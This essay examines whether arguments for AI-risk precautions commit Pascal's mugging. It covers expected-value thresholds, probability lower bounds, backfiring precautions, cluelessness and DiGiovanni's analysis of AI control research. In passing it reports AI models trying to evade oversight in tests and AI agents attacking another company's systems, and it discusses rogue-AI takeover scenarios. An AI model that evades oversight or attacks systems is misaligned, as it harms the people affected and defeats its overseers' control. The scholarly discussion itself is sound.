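Under the break-even formula, the larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability at which a precaution is worth its cost. Spending $1 billion to prevent a loss of $100 trillion makes sense if it lowers the chance of the loss by 1 in 100,000. If the loss is a million times larger, a reduction of 1 in 100 billion is enough. An advocate who can assume a loss of any size can therefore justify almost any precaution. Critics call this *Pascalian reasoning*, which means letting an enormous payoff decide a choice even though its probability is tiny or unsupported.

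### The wager and the mugging

In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a sensible person should try to believe in God. Believers lose a little if God does not exist and gain an eternity of happiness if God does. An infinite gain has an infinite expected value at any probability above zero, so no finite loss can outweigh it. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists. Each offers an infinite payoff, so the calculation no longer favours belief.

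The problem arises even when the stakes are finite. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. The number is so large that a much smaller one of the same kind is already a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, with more than 7 trillion layers. Yet it can be described in a few symbols, and the standard formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Adding a symbol or two to the threat therefore lowers its probability only slightly but increases the number of victims enormously. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to maximise expected value would let such threats override everything else.

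In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer with manageable numbers. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days and Pascal gives up only one, so he hands over the wallet. In general, a gamble with stake *c* and probability *p* of success is worth taking if the payoff is above *c*/*p*. If there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, some payoff will always be large enough.

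Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable. If his probability of receiving *x* happy days is always below 1 in *x* million, his expected gain is always less than a millionth of a happy day. In Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), the mugger responds by bringing in a crowd of accomplices who make the same promise, and the crowd grows faster than the probability falls. Pascal can then choose a probability that falls faster still, but his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

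Their own solution is a version of the many-gods objection. If Pascal takes the mugger's story seriously, he should also consider that someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. He has no reason to think this less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses research on existential risk to make the problem harder to dismiss. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a plague is coming and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs the price of one more pint to finish the cure. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. Since ten quadrillion people might live on Earth in the future, buying the pint saves ten lives on average. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, it still saves a tenth of a life on average. The stranger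 adds that every choice is like this, since driving to one shop rather than another might kill a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war.

Pascal replies that he could invent a similar story about the other shop, and the stranger answers that the two stories are unlikely to balance exactly. This is true, but Pascal cannot tell which story outweighs the other, so Hiller and Hasan's reply seems adequate in the case of the shops. It would not justify ignoring a danger for which the evidence pointed in one direction.

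### The comparison with AI policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn about Pascal's wager. They note that some people assign extinction an almost unlimited negative value, because it would prevent the existence of everyone who might ever have been born. On this view, reducing existential risk should always be everyone's top priority. They think policymakers mostly ignore such arguments, but that the idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

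Their second argument does not depend on future generations. A catastrophe could kill billions of people, so even a 1% risk carries enormous expected harm. Taken at face value, that estimate would mean governments should multiply their spending many times over and consider stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that basing such decisions on estimates that no method supports would be very unwise.

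But 1% is not minute, and billions of lives are not an infinite stake. The objection is really that the 1% lacks good support. If it had good support, a government that took it very seriously would not be making Pascal's mistake. The government would still have to weigh how much each measure reduced the risk against the measure's drawbacks, so a 1% risk does not by itself justify a halt.

People who call AI safety work Pascalian may therefore be making any of three claims:

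- a catastrophe is so unlikely that only its size makes it seem important;
- the work is so unlikely to change the outcome that only the stakes make it seem worthwhile;
- nobody has grounds for the probabilities, so the size of the stakes is doing all the work.

### Whether the danger is minute

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan answers the claim that a catastrophe is too unlikely to consider. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to die out in the next ten years. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them relied on multiplying a tiny probability by the number of future people. Brennan's own reluctant estimate is 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair, and people can think about chances of that size without falling into paradox.

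This shows that safety workers, given what they believe, are not reasoning as Pascal did. Their beliefs may still be wrong, since people who think extinction likely are more inclined to take such jobs, and Brennan mentions the danger of groupthink. But even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were much less worried, had a median estimate of 0.38%, which is also too high to be Pascalian.

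Brennan also goes further than the figures support in arguing that uncertainty about whether a technology will cause extinction justifies heavy-handed regulation, including a ban on deploying advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned. Like other requirements to prove safety, such a ban could amount to a halt, and the 1% figure is not enough to justify a halt.

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that even a probability of one in a million is not small enough to be Pascalian. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. On a typical flight, the chance of an engine failure is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a fatal crash caused by one is below 1 in a million. Airlines nevertheless use aircraft that can fly after losing an engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. These precautions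 each remove only part of a tiny risk, but most people admire the pilots for taking them.

Airlines, however, face the risk repeatedly. At one crash per million flights, ten million flights would lead to about ten crashes, so an airline regulator is guarding against crashes that are likely to happen. Lewis's other main example is better because it concerns a single event. He puts the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. He puts it lower still now that astronomers have looked for the largest objects and found none on course to hit the Earth, yet most people are glad that the search continues.

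Lewis does not claim that every risk of this size deserves a large budget. If the risk were a thousand times smaller, the same work would be worth a thousand times less, other things being equal. Suppose the baseline risk from AI were one in a million and extinction counted as a loss of $3,400 trillion, the figure for American lives alone. The expected loss would be $3.4 billion, and a programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth $34 million. On those figures, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give a government good reason to reject a $1 billion programme.

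### Whether the work can make a difference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author on the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, argued in 2026 that a high baseline risk does not answer the charge. In his example, everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all of humanity to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think he almost certainly can't, but he points out that billions of souls are at stake and that the probability of hell is 50%, which is hardly remote.

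It would still be foolish to pay him, because the probability that paying changes the result is minute. Similarly, someone who puts the baseline risk from AI at 10% or 50% has not yet said how much a particular piece of work changes that risk, which is its marginal impact. One of Brennan's readers, who works in AI safety, pointed out this gap in Brennan's reply.

Thornley thinks the work passes the test anyway, because the outcome is still undecided and he estimates that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will influence it most. This is the weakest part of his argument, because being connected to powerful people is much easier than changing their minds. If each person in a chain of four had a 1% chance of persuading the next, the message would get through one time in 100 million. Many other people are equally close to the same leaders,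 and some of them want the opposite.

A defender would do better to estimate what a project achieves. Suppose there is a 10% chance of superintelligent AI within a century, and that a team of five researchers adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that it is safe over their whole careers. The team then has a 0.03% chance of making the difference, which is 0.006% per person, or about 1 in 17,000. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad (2025) quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, more cautiously suggest a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year for 40 years, that lower bound comes to only 1 in 10 million per career.

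The two estimates differ by a factor of about 600. They are compatible, because Greaves and MacAskill give a lower limit, but the gap shows how little anyone knows about marginal impact. Both estimates also have to include the chance that the work makes matters worse.

The relevant probability also depends on who is deciding. A 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference might well put off a person choosing a career. But a government that can fund the whole programme should look at the chance that the programme succeeds, which is much larger. Greaves and MacAskill therefore reject the charge of fanaticism "at least at the societal level". The modest conclusion is about what society should pay for, so it can hold even if no individual researcher is likely to make a difference.

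### Probabilities without support

The philosopher Richard Chappell has proposed that a gamble is Pascalian when its probability is tiny and has no solid basis. On this view, even a tiny probability can guide action if the evidence for it is good. In an election with 100 million voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is perhaps between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. If the better government would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people, the expected value of the vote to all of them together is at least $100. A larger electorate makes the vote less likely to matter but increases the number of people who benefit if it does. This reasoning is sound because people understand how elections work, whereas the probability that Pascal's mugger will keep his promise is a guess that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

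Chappell adds, borrowing an argument from Holden Karnofsky, that a poorly supported estimate should be adjusted towards what one would have expected without it. Suppose most projects do between −2 and 2 units of good per dollar, in a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a new project does 1,000 units, but the estimate has a standard error of 1,000. The adjusted value is then

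1,000 × 1² / (1² + 1,000²)

which is about 0.001 units. The huge estimate is almost worthless because it carries so little information. If projects a thousand times better than average do sometimes occur, the adjustment should be much smaller.

Chappell's proposal creates a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to act on AI risk without a probability. They can avoid the charge of Pascalian reasoning only by showing that the probability has good support or that it isn't tiny. People who appeal to uncertainty start by conceding that no number has good support. They also cannot say that the probability isn't tiny, because they decline to give one.

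The five-step argument for precautions applies uncomfortably well to Bostrom's mugger. Nobody can rule out that he has magic powers, and the stakes are vast. Handing over the wallet costs little and will work if he is honest. He is also about to leave, so there is no time to wait for proof. If being unable to rule out a catastrophe justifies a modest investment in AI safety, it seems to justify giving the mugger the wallet too. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal considers refusing to give any probability, but he can find no reason to refuse except his wish to escape. He also fears that if he refuses here, he may have to refuse everywhere.

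The critics face a similar problem, because if the probability has no basis, they can't justify calling it tiny any more than calling it large. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by saying only that the published figures *may* be too high and leaving the burden of proof with those who want restrictions. Anyone asking for money to reduce AI risk also has to give some reason to spend it on that danger rather than on the one the mugger threatens.

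### Defending a lower bound

The most promising reply is to defend a lower limit on the probability instead of a single number. In *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell notes that existential risk can be estimated in several ways, such as extrapolating from humanity's survival so far, deferring to experts or examining the arguments directly. Someone who doesn't know which method is best should give some weight to each, including those that imply a high risk. If a method that puts the risk at 10% gets a weight of 5%, the overall risk is at least 0.5%, whatever the other methods imply. For the overall risk to be below one in a million, that method's weight would have to be below 1 in 100,000.

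Chappell considers any probability from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for all existential risks this century, and leans towards 1%. He admits that these are "basically made-up numbers" that he cannot robustly defend. The argument is still useful because it shows how confident a person must be to dismiss the danger completely, but it depends on whether the gloomy method deserves a weight of 5%.

Thorstad objects to this step, which he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. Someone using it says that a bold claim surely deserves *some* serious probability, without giving evidence for the claim, and then argues from the size of the stakes. Thorstad replies with the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless bold claims about the future are incompatible with one another, so most of them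 must have very low probabilities. On his view, a claim starts with a trivial probability, and its defender has to justify a larger one.

He also warns against making the same move repeatedly. If an argument relies on five independent bold claims, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 10 billion. This is a strong objection to arguments about the very distant future, which may depend on existential risk being high now, falling dramatically within a few centuries and staying low for a million years or more.

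Chappell responded that he had been explaining how expected value works, using 1% as an illustration, and that the carol hypothesis is far less credible than the claims Thorstad attacks. He is right that they should argue about credibility, and Thorstad wants that too.

The modest conclusion requires fewer bold claims than the argument about the distant future. It requires that AI catastrophe is a real possibility in the near term and that some available measure would reduce the danger. Thorstad thinks both claims still lack sufficient evidence, but they have more in their favour than the carols do. AI models have tried to evade oversight in tests, and a group of AI agents has attacked another company's systems. This evidence doesn't establish the probability of extinction, but evidence of this kind can distinguish a claim from the enormous number of arbitrary stories.

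Indifference would be a much worse basis for a lower bound. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a model in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that someone with no opinion about the layers should assign a higher probability to doom than one might first suggest, because of how the layers are related. Four independent layers that each have a 50% chance of failing give about a 6% chance of doom, but if they always fail together, the chance is 50%. Both results depend on the 50% assumed for each layer, which has no better support than Alexander's 50% rule.

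The lower bound can be very low and still justify action. Even if only American lives count, a baseline risk of 0.1% is enough to justify a $1 billion programme that removes 0.03% of that risk. Someone who can defend figures like these can answer the comparison with the mugger without a precise probability.

### Ranges and bounded stakes

Using a range of probabilities does not answer the charge unless there is evidence for the ends of the range. In Hiller and Hasan's example, Pascal uses a range from just above zero to 1 in 10 quadrillion. Under maximality, he may either keep his wallet or hand it over. Under Γ-maximin, which compares the lowest expected values, he should refuse Bostrom's offer, because at the bottom of the range he would just lose the wallet. But he should pay Yudkowsky's mugger, because the worst case for refusing is at the top of the range, where the expected number of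 deaths is enormous. An AI catastrophe is also a threatened loss, so anyone who uses Γ-maximin to defend acting on AI risk needs evidence that the top of the range is high enough to matter. Otherwise the same reasoning will apply to any made-up threat.

The other possibility is to limit the stakes by counting only people who already exist, as Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case does. This puts a ceiling on the payoff. At $10 million per life, $1 billion has to save at least 100 lives on average, so the smallest worthwhile reduction in the risk of extinction depends on who counts:

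| Lives at stake | Smallest reduction in risk worth $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 340 million (United States) | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 8 billion (the world today) | 1 in 80 million |
| 10 quadrillion (Balfour's future) | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 10⁵² (a figure some longtermists use) | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |

Counting only people now alive rules out the most extreme arguments. Nobody could then defend a billion-dollar programme by saying it might have a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. A defender still has to argue that the true reduction in risk is above the limit of 1 in 3.4 million, but evidence could bear on a claim of that size, as it could not for 1 in 10⁵⁰.

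Limiting the stakes works less well against small requests. If 8 billion lives are at stake, a stranger who asks for $10 needs only about a 1 in 8 quadrillion chance of saving everyone to justify the payment. The low cost that strengthens the case for modest precautions equally strengthens the case for paying him, and he could come back every day with a new story. Limiting the stakes therefore keeps society from spending huge sums on fantasies but does not show which cheap precautions are worth the money.

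### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct response to the mugger is to round every probability below some threshold down to zero before calculating expected values. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019 under the name *Nicolausian discounting*. Other philosophers, including Petra Kosonen, have also examined the idea.

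Thorstad lists three proposals for where to put the threshold: around 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from Émile Borel, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion, from Monton. Under Monton's threshold, Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet, because his probability is only 1 in 10 quadrillion, but Balfour's Pascal would still buy the pint, because his probability of 1 in a quadrillion is just above the threshold.

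The choice of threshold matters a great deal for AI safety. If Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound is correct and the effect is proportional to the amount given, a donor has to give $1 billion to reach Condorcet's threshold, $100 million to reach Borel's, and five cents to reach Monton's.

A deeper problem is that people can divide any risk until each piece is negligible. Hiller and Hasan's mugger tells Pascal not to worry about a blow to the head, because it is extremely unlikely to come at any particular quadrillionth of a second. Lewis gives a more ordinary example, estimating very roughly that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Under Condorcet's threshold, a pedestrian could ignore this risk every time, but someone who crossed this way once a day for 50 years would have about a 14% chance of serious injury.

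It helps to add similar outcomes together before applying the threshold. One can rank all the outcomes from best to worst and ignore only the extremes whose combined probability is small enough. Pascal would then add up the probabilities of the blow landing at each possible moment and step away from the mugger. But this method leaves open whether the pedestrian should consider one crossing, a year of crossings or a lifetime of them. It also leaves open whether a thousand donors who give $1 million each should judge their own gifts, which all fall below Borel's threshold, or the whole billion, which is well above it.

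Ordinary precautions have the same structure. Kokotajlo (2018) notes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that rejects mainstream work on the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He thinks it is naive to prioritize existential risk over everything else because of a one in a quadrillion chance, but equally naive to dismiss people who worry about the long term as victims of Pascal's mugging.

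Hiller and Hasan reject discounting small probabilities as a general rule. They would ignore a remote possibility only when an equally credible opposite possibility cancels it, however small or large the probabilities are. This avoids the problem of slicing, because dividing a danger into pieces does not produce an opposite possibility that cancels it. At each moment, Pascal is still less likely to be hit if he moves away. For AI safety research, the test is whether a programme is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which takes evidence about the programme itself.

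## When precautions might do harm

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a precaution reduces the danger or, at worst, does nothing. The main exception was the future in which preparation and restriction both misfire. But people who don't understand how a system works may not know which way their actions will push it. Deep uncertainty then applies to the effects of precautions as well as to the probability of a catastrophe.

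A programme that costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk of a $100 trillion loss breaks even if the annual probability of that loss is 0.1%. If the programme instead has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%, it removes only 0.2% on average, and the break-even probability rises to 0.5%.

Now suppose we can say only that the chance of backfiring is between 20% and 60%. The programme's average effect then ranges from removing 0.6% of the risk to adding 0.2%. Lowering the price cannot settle whether the programme is worthwhile, because at a 60% chance of backfiring it would be harmful even if it were free. The argument that a cheap enough measure is worth its cost at any probability the evidence allows therefore works only if the measure helps on average.

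### How work on AI risk could backfire

Safety research can make AI more useful, which gives companies a reason to build and sell more of it. The usual example is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, and several of them hoped it would help keep AI systems in line with what people want. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train models to follow instructions. People preferred one such model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, and other companies hurried to compete.

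This is good evidence that safety research can make a product better, but much weaker evidence that the research brought dangerous AI closer, because nobody knows how long other companies would have taken to find the same method or a substitute. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, argued in 2023 that simpler techniques would have fixed many of the same problems and that the benefits outweighed a fairly small acceleration. He was judging his own work, but neither he nor his critics can measure the acceleration.

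The pauses of 2026 show a more direct link. In September, OpenAI made restarting its training depend on additional safeguards, so anyone who supplies those safeguards also shortens the pause. This may do no harm if the safeguards work, but if they only make the company feel safe, it would have been better off without them.

Warnings may backfire by persuading people that AI is powerful enough to be worth owning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for years, had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in building it, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees worried about safety later founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI.

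Altman was in a position to know why people founded OpenAI, but one participant's remark on social media doesn't establish how much difference the warnings made. Large technology companies were already investing in AI for commercial reasons. The warnings also led to safety research, government testing and international summits, so even if they greatly sped up AI development, that would not prove they did harm on balance.

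The third case is delay. There is evidence from medicine that caution can lead to deaths. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs work, and companies then introduced far fewer of them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones, though others disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. But shortly before the law changed, a cautious American official had kept thalidomide off the US market, and in other countries that drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

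For AI the size of the loss is a guess, but it can be put into the same terms as the danger. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in twenty, a year's delay would cost 3 million lives. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, and counting every life equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. That is roughly a tenth of the superforecasters' median risk of 0.38%, or just over a hundredth of the experts' 3%. (Many of the people whom better medicine would save are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would make delay look better.)

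Delay is mainly a problem for the strong conclusion, since research and monitoring need not cause any. Acceleration and rivalry are problems for the modest conclusion too. So is the possibility that a policy leaves people less able to defend themselves, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to do.

### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned cases like these into a general objection, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strong precautionary principle requires governments to regulate whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects that regulation might cause such harm too. A government that closes nuclear power stations may end up burning more coal, and one that demands long drug trials leaves some patients untreated. If the principle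 forbids every option that might do serious harm, it forbids both regulating and doing nothing.

Applied to AI, the precautionary principle would forbid building advanced systems because they might escape control. It would also forbid a halt, because a halt might leave diseases uncured or give a reckless country time to take the lead. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone who has been reading about rogue AI will see that the principle restricts companies but miss that it also restricts regulators.

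Weaker versions of the precautionary principle avoid the paralysis. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein accepts this version, which only rules out one excuse for inaction and forbids nothing. The five-step argument for modest precautions is a principle of this kind.

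The philosopher Daniel Steel suggests a test that allows somewhat stronger versions of the precautionary principle. A precaution fails the test if the principle used to justify it would also rule it out. Suppose the principle is that governments should prevent any scientifically plausible threat to a million lives. This principle can justify incident reporting, since nobody has described a plausible way for incident reports to cause a million deaths, but it can't justify halting AI development for a year if the halt would plausibly cause 3 million deaths.

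Both replies limit attention to harms for which somebody has evidence. "Cost-effective" has to mean cost-effective after allowing for side effects, so a defender still has to look for them. A harder objection concerns effects that nobody can find.

### Cluelessness

Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that helping an old woman across a road delays you and her by a few seconds. This delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A slightly different moment of conception means a different child, who will do different things for a lifetime and have different descendants. The benefit to the old woman is tiny compared with these effects.

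The good and bad effects of an action will almost certainly not cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 point, the total will on average be about 80 points away from zero, and further away with more effects. Greaves answers that the effects cancel in expectation, much as the stories about the mugger did for Hiller and Hasan. If you can imagine that helping the woman leads to the birth of a dictator, you can equally well imagine that *not* helping her does.

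This answer relies on giving equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Used as a general rule, this leads to contradictions, as Alexander's 50% rule did. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the correct, narrower rule, but thinks it clearly applies to the dictator stories.

Other cases have no such symmetry. Greaves calls them cases of *complex* cluelessness, and they have three features:

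- there are some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better;
- there are other reasons to think that the alternative's will be;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, both directly and by changing how many children parents choose to have. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. They are not mirror images of each other, so nothing guarantees that they balance. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.)

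Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in this position should have a range of probabilities. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) works out what follows under maximality. He compares the bednet charity, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with one that spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a sick child. Bednets may also affect population, economic growth and the environment, and through them the chance that humanity dies out. If the whole future counts, changing that chance by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the child's life. Mogensen thinks the evidence is too ambiguous to rule out all the probabilities on which granting wishes does more good. Under maximality, someone who cares only about the total good then has no reason to prefer either charity, even though saving a life seems obviously better.

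Mogensen expects the same to hold for efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. There is no good evidence that these efforts work and little prospect of getting any, and the intuitive guesses people use instead have a poor record. He admits that he cannot prove the range must be so wide, and relies on an intuition he expects others to share. But people who stress how much a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth can't easily dismiss his argument, because a tiny increase would matter just as much.

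### The argument from unawareness

Mogensen's reasons for doubt are mostly effects that people can name. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds the effects that nobody has thought of. In outline, the argument is:

1. An impartial altruist, who cares equally about everyone who will ever live, has to compare actions by their total consequences.
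2. People can describe the possible futures only in broad terms, and many of those that matter have never occurred to anyone.
3. Any single value for such a vaguely described future would be arbitrary. The value of a strategy is therefore an interval, which contains its expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details.
4. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of these ways.
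5. For AI safety work and its alternatives, some of them favour acting and others favour not acting.
6. So impartial concern for all consequences gives no reason to prefer either.

The broad description "AI with the wrong aims takes over" illustrates step 3. It covers both a future in which the AI fills the universe with paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the universe. Suppose the first is worth 0 points and the second 10. If one reasonable view gives the paperclip future a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the value of "AI takes over" is anything from 2 to 8.

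Step 4 applies maximality again. The comparison between acting and not acting fails only if acting is better under some assumptions and worse under others. Overlapping intervals are not enough to show this. If acting is worth between 1 and 11 points and not acting between 0 and 10, the intervals overlap, but acting might still be worth exactly 1 point more under every set of assumptions.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to think that some will. One is that people's ideas are a biased sample of the ideas they could have had. People who like to act tend to think of ways acting could help, and cautious people tend to think of dangers. Friends, reading and personal interests distort the sample further. Nobody knows which way the sample is biased overall, so nobody can correct for it.

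The other reason is that dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help enough. DiGiovanni's example is campaigning for the welfare of AI systems. It might prevent great cruelty, but it might also increase public sympathy for AI systems enough to make it easier for a dangerous one to take over. One could separate the cases by how hard it is to tell whether an AI system has feelings, how much sympathy the public already has and how cooperative AI systems are. But it is hard to say which effect would be larger even within one of these categories, and each new question multiplies the number of categories.

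### DiGiovanni's worked case

The argument is easiest to assess in DiGiovanni's own example, research on *AI control*. This means methods of using AI systems safely even if they might be working against the people in charge. DiGiovanni sorts the long-run future into four kinds. Rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans might permanently fix the values that guide civilisation as it spreads into space, and everything else goes under "other". The research changes the probability of each kind, and its value is

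ΔP(rogue) × V(rogue) + ΔP(benevolent) × V(benevolent) + ΔP(malevolent) × V(malevolent) + ΔP(other) × V(other)

where ΔP is the change in probability, V is the value of that kind of future, and the four changes add up to zero. DiGiovanni gives every quantity a range. The research might lower the chance of rogue AI by 2 percentage points or raise it by 1, for instance by making companies complacent. A future under rogue AI is worth between 0 and 1, one under benevolent humans between 0.2 and 2, one under malevolent humans between −0.5 and 0.1, and any other between −0.2 and 1.5.

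In one calculation, the research lowers the chance of rogue AI by 2 points. It raises the chance of benevolent humans by 1 point, of malevolent humans by 0.1 and of other futures by 0.9. With values of 0.7 for rogue AI, 2 for benevolent humans, −0.2 for malevolent humans and 0 for the rest, the total is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If benevolent humans are worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122. DiGiovanni does this three times, each time starting from a different set of values and changing one feature:

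| What changes | Favourable version | Total | Unfavourable version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | 2 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of rogue AI | Falls by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| What replaces rogue AI when its chance falls by 0.2 points | Benevolent humans only | +0.0010 | Mostly other futures, such as a ruinous war | −0.0003 |

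In the first row, the research has its intended effect, but that effect turns out not to be an improvement. In the second, the research has the opposite of its intended effect. In the third, it makes rogue AI less likely, but mainly by making something else more likely. A measure has to avoid all three failures to be reliably good.

DiGiovanni says that the numbers come out of thin air, and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The example shows that a small change in assumptions can reverse the result, but not that all the assumptions are reasonable. The unfavourable version in the first row makes a universe run by rogue AI more than three times as valuable as one run by benevolent humans, which many people would exclude from the start. The other two rows are harder to dismiss because they resemble the cases of safety research and rivalry.

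Under maximality, the conclusion permits both AI safety work and doing nothing, without implying that the work is useless. In *Cluelessness*, a later summary, DiGiovanni (2026) adds that people may still have other kinds of reasons, such as honesty or compassion. The lack of guidance applies only to the attempt to add up all the consequences, for everyone and for all time.

### Acting as if the probabilities were precise

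One response is to reject the intervals. Gregory Lewis, who defended precautions against very small risks, argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) that being clueless means having a fragile estimate, one that new evidence could easily change. If someone's best guess, however fragile, is that control research is slightly more likely to help than to harm, that person should support it and keep looking for evidence. Lewis also thinks people make better decisions with precise numbers than with ranges. Forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions without being able to list everything that might happen, and he sees no reason why similar guesses about which actions do good should be worthless.

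DiGiovanni replies that this assumes what it needs to prove. Nobody has observed how well people's guesses track the total good, so anyone who says that precise guesses lead to better decisions must already have a way to tell which decisions were better. Success in forecasting elections is some evidence, but one would have to weigh it against the biases in what occurs to people, and there is no agreed way to do that.

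Others, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, say that unknown effects cancel out in expectation, as in Greaves's simple cases. DiGiovanni objects that the balance would have to be exact, and that discovering one new effect should change people's view of those still undiscovered. A reader answered that we would then know which way to adjust our estimates, so we would not be clueless. DiGiovanni responded that the discoveries point in several directions, and their overall implication is unclear. This describes complex cluelessness fairly, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that "unclear" just means "close to even".

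Another worry is that the argument proves too much, because people also overlook possibilities in everyday decisions, such as what to have for lunch, and don't suspend judgment about those. DiGiovanni would suspend judgment only once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about missing details, and thinks comparisons of the total good are far past that point. This distinction makes sense in principle, but to apply it people would have to judge how much they are missing.

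This reply isn't available to someone who has declined to give precise probabilities. A person who says the evidence can't distinguish 1% from 5% can't then claim it shows control research to be 51% likely to help. The exception is people who have a number of their own and decline only to use it in public, because they can't justify it to others. They can rely on that number when choosing their own donations or career, but not when asking a government for money.

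### Setting unclear effects aside

A second reply keeps the ranges but doesn't require adding up every effect. If I have no idea whether an action's remote effects are good or bad, perhaps I may set them aside and decide based on the effects I can assess. On this view, bednets are better than wishes because they save children, and the long-run effects on population don't count for either side. Someone without precise probabilities can use this reply because it depends only on which effects are clear.

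DiGiovanni objects that there is no principled way to group effects when deciding which to bracket, or set aside. Suppose control research will prevent some accidents, will bring medical advances sooner and might make a war more likely. If we treat the war as a separate, unclear effect and set it aside, the research looks excellent. If we group the medical advances and the war as "effects of faster AI", that whole group is unclear, and we are left with only the prevented accidents. If we group all three, we set them all aside and have no effects left by which to judge the research.

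DiGiovanni notes that bracketing arguably favours causes with near-term benefits. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's test, it would therefore favour protecting hospital computers over researching systems that don't exist yet.

### Protecting people now alive

A government can also reply that its job is to protect its citizens, so it doesn't have to add up a policy's effects over the whole future of the universe. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case leaves out future generations and still supports a large budget if the measures work. DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't contradict this, since it applies only to impartial altruism and similarly far-reaching aims.

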